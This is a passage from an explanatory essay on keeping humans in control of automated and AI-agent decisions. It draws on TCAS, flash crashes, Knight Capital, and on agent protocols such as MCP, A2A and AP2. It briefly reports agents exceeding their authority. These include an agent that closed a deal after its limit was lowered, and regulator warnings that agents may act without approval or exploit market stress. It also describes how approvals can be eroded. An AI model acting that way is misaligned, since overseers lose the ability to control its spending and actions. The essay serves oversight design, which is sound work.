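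If the agency would have bought the algorithm anyway, even a caseworker who catches one error in ten does some good, provided she doesn't overturn too many correct decisions. If the agency approved the algorithm because she would be there, the results should be compared with not using it at all, and she may be part of the harm.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports any human oversight it proposes, ideally evidence from tests of people working with the algorithm. The public and its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without their approval. A hospital that followed this procedure would have to measure its officer's catch rate before it bought the agent.

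One good reply is that an institution can approve a bad system as easily as a person can. A former Cigna official who helped devise PxDx told ProPublica that the team sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who "sent it back saying it was OK". UnitedHealth has its AI Review Board. Green would answer that the review he proposes is public and independent of whoever wants the system, and that neither company's review was. But he wrote about government agencies, and it is less clear who would do the review for a private insurer, though a regulator could if it had the staff.

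Another reply is that reviewing an agent in advance can't reveal everything it will do. Mitchell and colleagues add that thorough testing of agents that take many steps costs more than most organisations can afford. Somebody would still have to be able to stop the agent while it is running. Johann Laux (2023) takes a middle position in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. He would keep human overseers but add rules that assume they may fail, such as collective decisions and mandates that expire.

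These replies show that Green's review can't replace the officer's power to refuse, but they don't weaken his point about what should come first. Whoever wants to use a system should have to show that the review works before relying on it as a reason to go ahead.

### Whether competition removes the reviewer

Even an institution that wanted to keep its reviewers might not be able to afford them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*, about how people could lose influence over society without any AI system seizing power. As it applies to human decisions, it has five steps:

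1. AI systems become able to do more and more of the work of deciding, at lower cost and higher speed than people.
2. An organisation that keeps people deciding therefore pays more and acts more slowly.
3. Competition favours the organisations that don't, so the others must copy them or lose ground.
4. Companies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As the need shrinks, so does the reason to serve them.
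5. People can't easily reverse this through politics, because the organisations that gain from it also gain political influence, and states compete with each other too.

The second step is the easiest to check against figures. A common figure is that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the cost of running an AI agent in a bank. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB, uses it to warn against requiring approval too broadly. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, where it covers only customer service in banking and only variable costs, those that rise with each task. McKinsey attributes it to its experience with clients and gives no data or method. It also says that computing costs are much higher for tasks such as writing code, which would make oversight's share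 smaller.

McKinsey's other numbers allow a rough estimate of what a bank would save by dropping human oversight. Using an agent to onboard 2,500 new customers costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and onboarding 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, so the second 2,500 customers add about $2 each. If oversight takes 70 to 75% of that, it costs about $1.45 per customer. Dropping it would cut the total cost by roughly a quarter to a third for 2,500 customers, and by 35 to 50% for 5,000, where fixed costs are a smaller share of the total. Larger banks would therefore be more tempted to drop oversight.

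Yet in the same article's example, two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents that open bank accounts, and McKinsey estimates that the cost per customer could still fall from $50–150 to $10–30. A bank that used agents and kept its reviewers would have much lower costs than one without agents, though higher costs than a rival with agents and no reviewers. These estimates support the second step, but not the idea that review makes agents unaffordable.

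The third step is true of only some reviews. If a €20 review saves a company €500 in avoided mistakes, a rival that drops it will lose money. Competition removes reviews whose benefits go to somebody else. A hospital pays for a wrongly approved order of gloves, so it has a reason to keep checking. The argument is strong for insurers, because wrongly denying a stay in a nursing facility harms the patient and saves the insurer money, at least until somebody appeals or sues. Former and current insurance executives told ProPublica that systems like Cigna's have existed in various forms throughout the industry, and HEALTH CARE un-covered notes that naviHealth also served Humana, a rival of UnitedHealth. This shows that the practice spread, but not that an insurer with slower reviewers would have lost business.

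Organisations also drop reviews without pressure from rivals. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that the technology company Cognizant is moving some of its internal agents from advance approval to monitoring as it comes to trust them more. This may be sensible if the agents' record justifies it.

A common rule could stop the race, because paying for a reviewer doesn't put an insurer at a disadvantage if all its competitors must do the same. Kulveit and colleagues' fifth step is meant to answer this objection, and it is the most speculative part of their argument. Governments have often imposed costly safety rules on powerful industries, and people keep their votes when they lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes. Nobody can yet test whether governments would act differently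 without that dependence. The first three steps already matter for a hospital or an insurer, and they hold whether or not the last two do.

### Making refusal affordable

The officer's payoffs can be used to compare remedies inside an organisation. Protected refusal means that nobody may penalise her for rejecting an order in good faith, even if the order turns out to be right. Dan Leiva, a consultant, argued for it in an interview with TechTarget: "if you give it a penalty, no one's going to push the red button". Equal paperwork means that approving and overriding require the same form. The table shows how likely a mistake must be before she is better off rejecting the order than approving it.

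| Arrangement | Chance of a mistake at which she starts to refuse |
|---|---|
| Current costs | Never |
| Equal paperwork | Above 86% |
| Protected refusal | Never, because the half-hour form remains |
| Both | Any doubt at all |
| Both, but she spends three minutes explaining each good order she rejected | Above 9%, as the hospital wants |

Neither measure achieves much alone, and together they go too far, because an officer who rejects every order she doubts even slightly will leave the wards short. The consequences she faces for each kind of mistake should be proportional to the harm it does the hospital. A wrong approval does ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal, so its consequences for her should be about ten times as serious.

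Requiring the same paperwork for approvals and overrides works only if the form is short. At half an hour each, her 80 daily orders would take 40 hours. A one-line reason that takes a minute to write would still add up to 80 minutes a day, and she could soon be pasting the same line into every approval. The hospital might ask for reasons only on the riskier orders, or drop the form for overrides and have someone else collect the reasons later. It still needs a record of her overrides to learn which of her doubts are worth heeding.

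Formal protection is also easy to get around. A manager can punish an officer for refusing orders by giving her worse shifts, without mentioning the refusals. It helps if the hospital checks a sample of rejected orders and reports the losses she prevented alongside the delays she caused. Suppose she rejects 30 orders in a month, 12 of which were wrong. A report that covers only delays would show 30 problems and omit the €120,000 she saved by blocking the wrong orders, at a cost of €18,000 from blocking the 18 good ones.

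Reviewers should also gain nothing from approving, which rules out bonuses for orders cleared and targets like the one STAT described. An insurer's reviewers should gain nothing from denials either. Subtler rewards, such as the goodwill of a manager whose own bonus depends on fast deliveries, are harder to remove. The officer could report to someone responsible for patient safety instead, although that person would have a reason to reward too many refusals. None of the experiments on reliance described so far tested these measures over months of real work, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, with some support from the recruiters and bankers who said they would put their employer's interests before fairness.

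Making the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, liable puts pressure on it from outside. An insurer must then pay for a wrong denial, so a reviewer who prevents one saves her employer money. The cost also falls on the party that sets the targets and writes the forms. But liability works only if patients sue. If just 2 in every 1,000 wrongly denied patients did, an insurer would still save money overall unless it paid each of them more than 500 times what it had saved on a denial. Much therefore depends on whether the courts let patients sue as a class. An insurer that loses can also still dismiss the reviewer who signed the denial, so she needs protection under the company's internal rules as well.

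## Human decisions in fast machine systems: air traffic and financial markets

An officer can't refuse an order that her agent places in two seconds, even if nobody would punish her for refusing. Pilots and traders faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Aircraft exchange collision warnings and trading programs exchange orders faster than people can deliberate. Investigators have reconstructed the worst failures almost second by second. The two fields found different remedies, partly because markets, unlike aircraft in flight, can stop for a few minutes.

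### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. (International rules call such systems ACAS.) It works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort for when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. A booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes what happens when two aircraft with the full version, TCAS II, come too close:

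1. Each aircraft's unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, altitude and rough direction from the replies.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left. Two airliners 12 km apart and closing at 360 metres a second have about 33 seconds.
3. When the time gets short, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic". They should look for the other aircraft and prepare, but not yet change course.
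4. If the danger remains, the units choose an escape. The first unit to identify a threat picks up or down and sends a message that restricts the other unit to the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice.
5. One crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". This instruction is a resolution advisory. The design assumes that pilots begin to respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if the unit later strengthens or reverses the instruction.

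The usual rate of climb or descent is 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Suppose the instruction comes 35 seconds before the paths cross. A crew that reacts in five seconds and takes about three more to reach the full rate will have moved roughly 700 feet by then. If the other crew moves as far in the opposite direction, the aircraft pass about 1,400 feet apart, but if both descend, they may still collide.

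### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same altitude over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. Both aircraft had TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), describes the sequence of events.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
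|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev is starting its descent |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
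| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice the message |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people died. The Boeing's crew had deferred to the machine and the Tupolev's to the controller, so both aircraft descended.

The controller had less information than the Tupolev's crew may have assumed. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his employer had tolerated for years. The visual conflict alert on his radar and the direct telephone lines were out of service for maintenance. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried to call him, but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller also couldn't see the instructions TCAS had given either crew.

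The rules on whether to follow TCAS or a controller were unclear, so it would be unfair to say that the Tupolev's crew simply ignored the right one. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, had issued training guidance in 1997 that told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, but BFU found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. The five men in the cockpit had half a minute to decide which to obey, and nobody acted on the copilot's correct objection.

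### Choosing in advance to defer

In October 2002, BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said. ICAO strengthened its procedures the next year in an amendment that Law (2003) publicised for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The British CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the pilots report the instruction, the controller may not try to change their path until they report that they are clear. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that its manoeuvre affects.

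Pilots who obey this rule defer to a machine, but people chose that deference beforehand, with time to study the evidence. This deference meets the conditions for justified deference unusually well. The task is narrow, since TCAS only tells pilots how fast to climb or descend. Its makers tested it in millions of simulated encounters. In 1982, Piedmont Airlines also flew it for about 900 hours on passenger flights with the display hidden from the pilots, so observers could judge its instructions before anyone relied on them. The FAA reports that safety studies predicted fewer than a tenth as many near-collisions with TCAS as without it, although TCAS would cause a few of its own. The units on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who substitutes her own judgement may also undermine the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision.

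Pilots can still refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, and stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence. US guidance also lets a crew disregard an instruction if they can see the other aircraft clearly enough to be sure of missing it. That exception is risky because, as ICAO warns, the aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the instruction, particularly at night.

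Other gaps are technical. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no avoidance instructions close to the ground. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided at about 278 feet near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The helicopter's instructor had twice told the controller that he had the airliner in sight. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), head of the US accident investigation agency (NTSB), testified that the controller was handling up to 12 aircraft and had reason to expect the helicopter to keep clear, because such arrangements usually worked. She cites a study in which experienced tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events. The tower's conflict alert gave this controller about 20 seconds. The NTSB wants a newer collision avoidance system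 to work at lower altitudes, and objects that a legislative proposal would only require a feasibility study.

Pilots didn't always follow the rule after it was settled. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to check how pilots responded to first instructions. Eight seconds after the instruction, pilots were following 38% of the 1,032 that the researchers could assess and flying opposite to 34%. This is a harsh test, since a pilot who reacts in the expected five seconds needs about three more to reach the required vertical rate. Among instructions that lasted at least 12 seconds, pilots were following 55% at 12 seconds and flying opposite to 17%. But they were correctly following only 21% of the instructions to climb, mostly because they climbed too slowly.

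The study didn't examine why. Poor training may explain some of it, because in the *TCAS RA Survey* about 5% of pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add a compliance measure to the data it shares with airlines in 2025. Engineers have also changed TCAS to cope better with pilots who don't defer to it. If one crew moves the wrong way and both aircraft are descending, newer units can reverse the instruction, which might have saved the aircraft at Überlingen.

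### The Flash Crash and a five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, mostly within a few minutes, and then recovered much of the loss nearly as fast. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

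An investment company wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. This created a feedback loop. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in one minute, the program's target for the next would be 9,000. If high-speed trading firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, the target would rise to 18,000, although no new buyers had arrived. The sale took about twenty minutes, while the company had once taken more than five hours to make a sale of this size.

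At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds because the next trades would have moved the price too far. Selling pressure eased and buying interest grew. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, so the pause probably helped by breaking the loop rather than by giving people time to deliberate. This is a single case, and the price might have recovered without the pause. Other investigators later blamed a British trader's fake orders for part of the fall, but in both accounts the pause came before the recovery.

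The pause applied only to the futures contract. Individual shares kept falling, and some traded at a cent while others traded at $100,000. Many trading firms' own systems had paused so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together they removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them. By contrast, an exchange that halts trading stops buyers and sellers at the same time.

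### Trading halts today

In 2010, a market-wide halt required the Dow to fall at least 10%, so that year's flash crash didn't trigger one. US regulators have since lowered the thresholds and added trading pauses for individual shares.

| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | It falls 13% | 15 minutes |
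| Market-wide, level 3 | It falls 20% | The rest of the day |
| Single share | Its price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Usually five minutes |

The first two levels don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A share's band depends on its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band usually extends 5% in each direction for large companies and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

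A 15-minute halt gives people time to read the news, call colleagues and withdraw orders they no longer want. The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. But a badly chosen threshold can cause the panic it is meant to calm. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, investors who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of its first four days under the rule, and the regulator then suspended the rule.

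Too many separate halts can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual securities 1,278 times. Many of these securities were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders found it hard to price a fund when they couldn't trade some of the shares inside it.

### Why nobody stopped Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC explained the cause in a 2013 order against the firm.

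A Knight technician had installed new trading software on seven of the firm's eight servers but missed the eighth, and the firm had no rule that a second person should check. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, so the function kept trading. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

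People had several chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error and Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Staff had no adequate procedure for such an emergency, and once trading began, they tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started Power Peg on those servers too and made the losses grow faster.

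The people at Knight had the authority and every reason to shut the system down, but they lacked a stop they could use before they understood the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted positions, but no software enforced it. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second.

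Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2010, brokers with access to an exchange must automatically check each order before sending it, and block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or looks like an error. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under this rule. European Union rules also require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

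A limit protects a firm only if staff can't easily click past it. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. Blocks the trader couldn't override stopped $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold about $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup in 2024, partly because it had no such block that would have rejected the whole order.

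### What regulators say about AI agents in trading

Power Peg and the selling program of 2010 followed fixed instructions, but regulators now have to consider agents that choose their own steps. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms relying on similar AI models might take similar positions and all sell at once. It also said a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, without anyone intending this.

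In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, the US brokerage regulator FINRA warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or reach results through too many steps for anyone to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to record and restrict agents' actions. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised British financial authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for stress tests of AI-related market shocks.

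These are warnings about what could happen, not findings about a crash that agents caused. The existing checks apply whether a person, a fixed program or an agent wrote the order, because the software examines only the order. They are therefore more useful against agents than rules that depend on understanding how the agent reasons. But an agent could stay within every limit on single orders and still follow a harmful strategy.

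### Applying three forms of decision to general-purpose agents

When machines act too fast for people to approve each action, people can still decide in three ways. They can set a rule beforehand, as aviation did with TCAS. They can build in pauses that give them time to decide, as exchanges do. They can also keep a working way to stop the system, which Knight didn't have.

A hospital can set some rules in advance. It could defer to its purchasing agent on reorders from approved suppliers if the quantity is within 20% of last month's, and block any product on a recall list. It could test the first rule as Piedmont tested TCAS, by having the agent prepare orders that nobody sends and comparing them with what the officer bought.

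This works less well the more open the task becomes. Engineers can simulate millions of ways for two aircraft to approach each other, but nobody can list the situations that an agent might meet if the hospital asks it to "sort out our supply problems". TCAS also changes slowly. Regulators approved the standard for one version in 1997 and for the next in 2008, so a record built up over years still described the system in use. An AI company may replace the model inside an agent several times a year. And both flight crews want to avoid a collision, so each can safely rely on instructions that the two units coordinate. The hospital and the supplier want different prices, and their agents may coordinate without error and still agree on a price that suits only the supplier.

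An exchange can use price to trigger a pause, because everyone can see it and it changes within seconds when something goes wrong. An agent that sends patients' records to the wrong company may not change the hospital's spending, so the hospital could watch several rough signs instead, such as orders per hour, money committed, or messages to new recipients. A sign can be very simple if the hospital knows what should never happen. OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a single message between them would have been reason enough to pause, provided someone was monitoring for it. People at the hospital must also be available when the pause begins. If nobody looks at the agent during a 15-minute halt, it will probably continue making the same mistake afterwards.

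The hospital also has to decide which agents to pause. If it pauses only its own, the supplier's warehouse may keep packing 800 cartons, much as individual stocks kept falling in 2010 after futures trading paused. Pausing every agent could delay an urgent drug. Exchanges can pause a whole market because they run it, but nobody runs all the agents that handle the hospital's orders.

A stop transfers best, because the hospital can use it without first knowing what went wrong. The hospital can set a daily spending limit in the payment system, outside the agent's control, and give the officer a way to freeze all purchases. Staff should practise using the stop, since Knight's engineers had to improvise and made the losses worse. They should also check that it halts other copies of the agent and tasks already scheduled.

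But a spending limit stops only expensive mistakes, so an order for €300 of the wrong ventilator filters would go through. Some harm is also done before any stop can prevent it. Exchanges were able to cancel thousands of trades after the Flash Crash because they had a record of each one and an earlier price to compare it with. The hospital can't undo the disclosure of a patient's file, so the agent must either be blocked from sending one or get a person's approval first.

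## Approval, spending limits and revocation between software agents

A spending limit in the hospital's payment system controls only the hospital's money. If the purchasing officer refuses an offer from a supplier's agent, her refusal has to reach the supplier in a form its software can read and check. Whether this is possible depends largely on agent protocols, the shared technical standards agents use to call tools, exchange tasks or make payments.

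Three protocols cover most of a purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools, such as a supplier's ordering system. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give each other tasks. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that a person authorised a purchase. Specifications like these use "MUST" for a requirement and "SHOULD" for a recommendation that a developer may set aside for good reason. Neither word ensures that developers comply, so it also matters who would notice a breach.

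### Refusing a tool call

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, allows a language model to find and call tools by itself. It recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the officer's software ask her to confirm sensitive operations and show her what it is about to send. Because these are only recommendations, a company can build an agent that orders gloves without asking anyone to confirm and still conform to the protocol. The supplier's server, however, must validate what it receives and limit how often anyone can call it, so the supplier has a firmer duty to protect its ordering system than the hospital's software has to let the officer refuse a call.

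The rules are stricter when a server asks a question, which MCP calls elicitation. Suppose the supplier's ordering tool needs to know whether a substitute is acceptable:

1. The hospital's software calls the tool.
2. The server replies that it needs input, and attaches a question and a short form.
3. The software shows the officer the question and which server is asking.
4. She accepts, declines, or closes the form without choosing.
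5. The software sends the original call again with her response attached.

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires her software to offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and to let her change her answers before it sends them. The server must be able to handle a refusal. However, her software doesn't have to support questions from servers. Servers can ask through a form or a web link, and must use the link for passwords and payment details. In practice, according to Vercel's *MCP elicitation form vs URL mode*, the choice depends on which the user's software supports. A form may arrive with answers already filled in, so if "accept substitute" is ticked by default, a tired officer can agree by pressing one button.

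The last step can also duplicate an order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Key Changes* (2026) explains that a broken connection loses the request, and that the software must send it again as a new one. The supplier might process both, so an officer who approved 800 boxes could receive 1,600. TinyFish's newsletter article *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites a US National Security Agency warning that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that sending a request twice has the same effect as sending it once. A supplier can prevent duplicate orders by having its server ignore a second call with the same order number.

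### Pausing a chain of agents

A2A assumes that each agent can see very little of the others. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the hospital's agent gets a description of the supplier's agent, a task number and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* lists these states, including "input required", which interrupts a task until the agent gets more information from the user.

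Another state, "authorisation required", covers a step beyond the agent's own authority, such as a destructive action that needs a person's approval. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes how an agent working for another agent may put its own task into the same state, and so may the next, until the chain of paused tasks reaches a person. If an agent in between answers the request instead of passing it on, that person never learns of it.

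According to the current draft, which AGNTCY quotes, A2A also doesn't define the scope, validity or revocation of an authorisation given in response to this state. When the officer approves a substitute, the hospital and the supplier have to agree between themselves whether she has approved one order or every similar order this month, and how she can withdraw her approval.

### Signed limits on a purchase

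AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that the shopping agent may be an attacker. The officer therefore records her decision in a digitally signed mandate, and the signature no longer matches if anyone changes the mandate. She approves it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. A checkout mandate shows the supplier what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment provider what it may pay.

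If the officer is present, she sees the final purchase and signs for it. If she will be absent, she signs "open" mandates beforehand that contain only limits. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* mentions allowed merchants and acceptable items among these limits. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase. The supplier and the payment provider must each use fixed code to check that this purchase fits the officer's limits.

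AP2 makes it much harder for an agent to ignore a limit than MCP does, because other parties check the agent's work. But the specification lets one company play every role, so the company that sells the hospital its agent could also run the approval screen and check the payments. A supplier may also verify a mandate using a list of trusted agent providers instead of the officer's own credential, in which case the supplier has only the provider's word that she approved anything.

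The three protocols differ in what they require. The first two A2A entries come from a version published in May 2025, which a newer one has replaced.

| Protocol | Mandatory | Recommended | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | A way to decline a server's question | A person who can deny any tool call | What the approval screen looks like |
| A2A | Authentication of every request | A pause when an agent needs extra credentials | What an approval covers and how to revoke it |
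| AP2 | Checks of each purchase against the signed limits | The earliest expiry that still allows the task | Delegation from one shopping agent to another |

### One order and one refusal

On Monday, the officer signs open mandates for up to 800 boxes of sterile gloves from two named brands, for at most €30,000 in total. The mandates expire on Friday at five. Her purchasing agent asks a sourcing agent at an outside buying service to find a supplier. The sourcing agent may negotiate a price of up to €28,000, or €35 a box, and reserve stock until Thursday noon, but may not buy anything.

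On Wednesday, a supplier's agent reports that the supplier has neither brand and offers a third at a 12% discount. That brand isn't on the list, so the sourcing and purchasing agents both pause their tasks. The officer remembers that surgeons have complained about the brand and declines the offer.

For her refusal to bind everyone, each party needs a record of it and something to check before it acts.

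| Party | What it records | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval screen | The exact offer, her refusal and the time | Which agent is asking, and for which order |
| Hospital's purchasing software | The refusal, linked to the offer and the mandate | Whether she has refused this product before |
| Buying service | Its own narrower limits and the refusal | Whether it has released all reserved stock |
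| Supplier | The refused offer | Whether a valid mandate covers these exact gloves, before packing them |
| Payment provider | What the agent has already spent under the mandate | Whether the payment fits the limits and the mandate is still in force |

AP2 requires the supplier and the payment provider to check the limits. The hospital has to arrange most of the rest through its own software and contracts. If it pays by invoice a month after delivery, the payment provider's check comes too late, so the supplier's check before packing matters most.

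If the buying service loses the message that the officer refused the third brand, the supplier should still reject the purchase, because that brand isn't on her list. But if the mandate had allowed any sterile gloves, the purchasing agent could sign for the refused brand an hour later and both checks would succeed, because declining an offer doesn't narrow a mandate. To rule out the brand, the officer would have to withdraw the mandate and sign a new one that excludes it.

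### Vague limits and growing authority

A new kind of limit in AP2 has to come with a procedure for testing it. A limit of "at most €30,000" is easy to test. An officer who wants "gloves that the surgeons like" has to name the brands, because the surgeons' preference is hard to test.

A precise limit can catch an error that a vague one misses. If the mandate allows "800" without a unit, an order for 800 cartons would pass the quantity check. But 800 cartons contain 8,000 boxes, which cost €280,000 at €35 each, so the order would fail the price check. The price check wouldn't be a reliable safeguard for a cheap product, because even ten times the intended quantity might cost less than the limit.

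Authority can also grow when agents delegate it. Suppose the purchasing agent lets two sourcing agents each buy gloves for up to €30,000. Neither exceeds the officer's limit, but together they can spend €60,000. If each then authorises two more agents in the same way, those four can spend €120,000. To prevent this, the hospital needs a rule about the total:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *s* ≤ *B*,

where *B* is the officer's limit, *s* is what her agent has already spent, and each *b* is a budget that it has delegated. The delegated mandates must also expire no later than hers and cover no other products. A sourcing agent can't check the total, because it sees only its own budget, so the hospital or its payment provider has to.

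There is no settled standard yet for approval, spending limits and revocation between software agents. Several proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. *DAAP* (2026) combines spending budgets with cascade revocation, in which withdrawing one agent's authority also withdraws any authority it has passed on. *AI-Auth* (2026) would reuse existing security standards and identify what they lack. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* would have let an agent's credentials record the chain of delegation and any requirement for human oversight, but the draft has expired.

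### When the summary differs from the action

The agent may do something other than what the officer approved. AP2 guards against this with a hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing even one letter of the document changes the code. The closed mandate contains the hash of the purchase, and the supplier must check that it matches the purchase. An agent therefore can't get the officer's signature for sterile gloves and use it to buy non-sterile ones.

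MCP has no equivalent check for its questions. The supplier's server writes the message that the officer reads, and the protocol doesn't tie that message to what the server does next. She might agree to "equivalent gloves" and get a brand she would have refused if the message had named it. A hash also doesn't help when a document is accurate but unclear, such as an order for "800" without a unit.

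### When nobody answers

MCP treats closing a form differently from declining it. If the officer closes it, the server might prompt her again later, and if she declines, it might offer an alternative. Both can be helpful, but repeated requests can also turn a refusal into an approval. If she or a colleague has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a bad substitute each time, it has a 41% chance of being approved within five requests (1 − 0.9⁵). The hospital should therefore attach her refusal to the product as well as to the request, so that the refusal still applies under a new request number.

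She may also never answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, includes an expense system that waits up to seven days for approval and then stops without paying. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. These are sample settings, and a hospital would have to adjust them to its suppliers, since a quote that expires after three hours would lapse before the first reminder.

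Using the earlier figures, a wrong order that goes through costs €10,000 and a good one that the hospital blocks costs €1,000. Refusing is therefore cheaper on average whenever an order has more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. Orders that reach the officer are usually doubtful, so refusal is the better default for gloves when nobody answers.

For an urgent drug, blocking a good order might do €50,000 worth of harm, and approving a bad one €10,000. Even if the order had a 20% chance of being wrong, refusing it would cost €40,000 on average and approving it €2,000. The hospital could count silence as approval, but then orders could go through without the officer's decision, and anyone could get a bad order approved by sending it while the officer was asleep. Having a second person on call seems better, although the hospital has to pay for one.

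### Revocation that arrives late

In the server-hardware example from Reid and colleagues, a manager lowered her agent's limit, but the agent had checked its authority only at the start and closed the deal anyway. The agent has to check its authority when it commits the money. One method is to ask a central service each time whether the mandate is still valid. Another is to give the agent authority that lasts only a few minutes, and renew it as long as nobody objects.

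If an agent commits €500 a minute and renews its authority every hour, it can spend up to €30,000 after the officer revokes that authority. Renewing every five minutes reduces the maximum to €2,500. With a central check, revocation takes effect sooner, but the service may be down when the agent needs it. Refusal is a sensible default here too, since otherwise anyone who could take the service offline could also disable revocation.

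AP2's main specification has no procedure for revoking a mandate early, which makes its recommendation of a short expiry more important. A2A's command for cancelling a task can't undo a completed one. *OpenA2A Agent Authorization Protocol (AAP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes a way for revocations to spread between organisations. Even if every agent adopted it, the hospital and its suppliers would still need to agree on who pays when a supplier accepts an order at 10:01 and the revocation arrives at 10:02.

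### Holding periods and reversible steps

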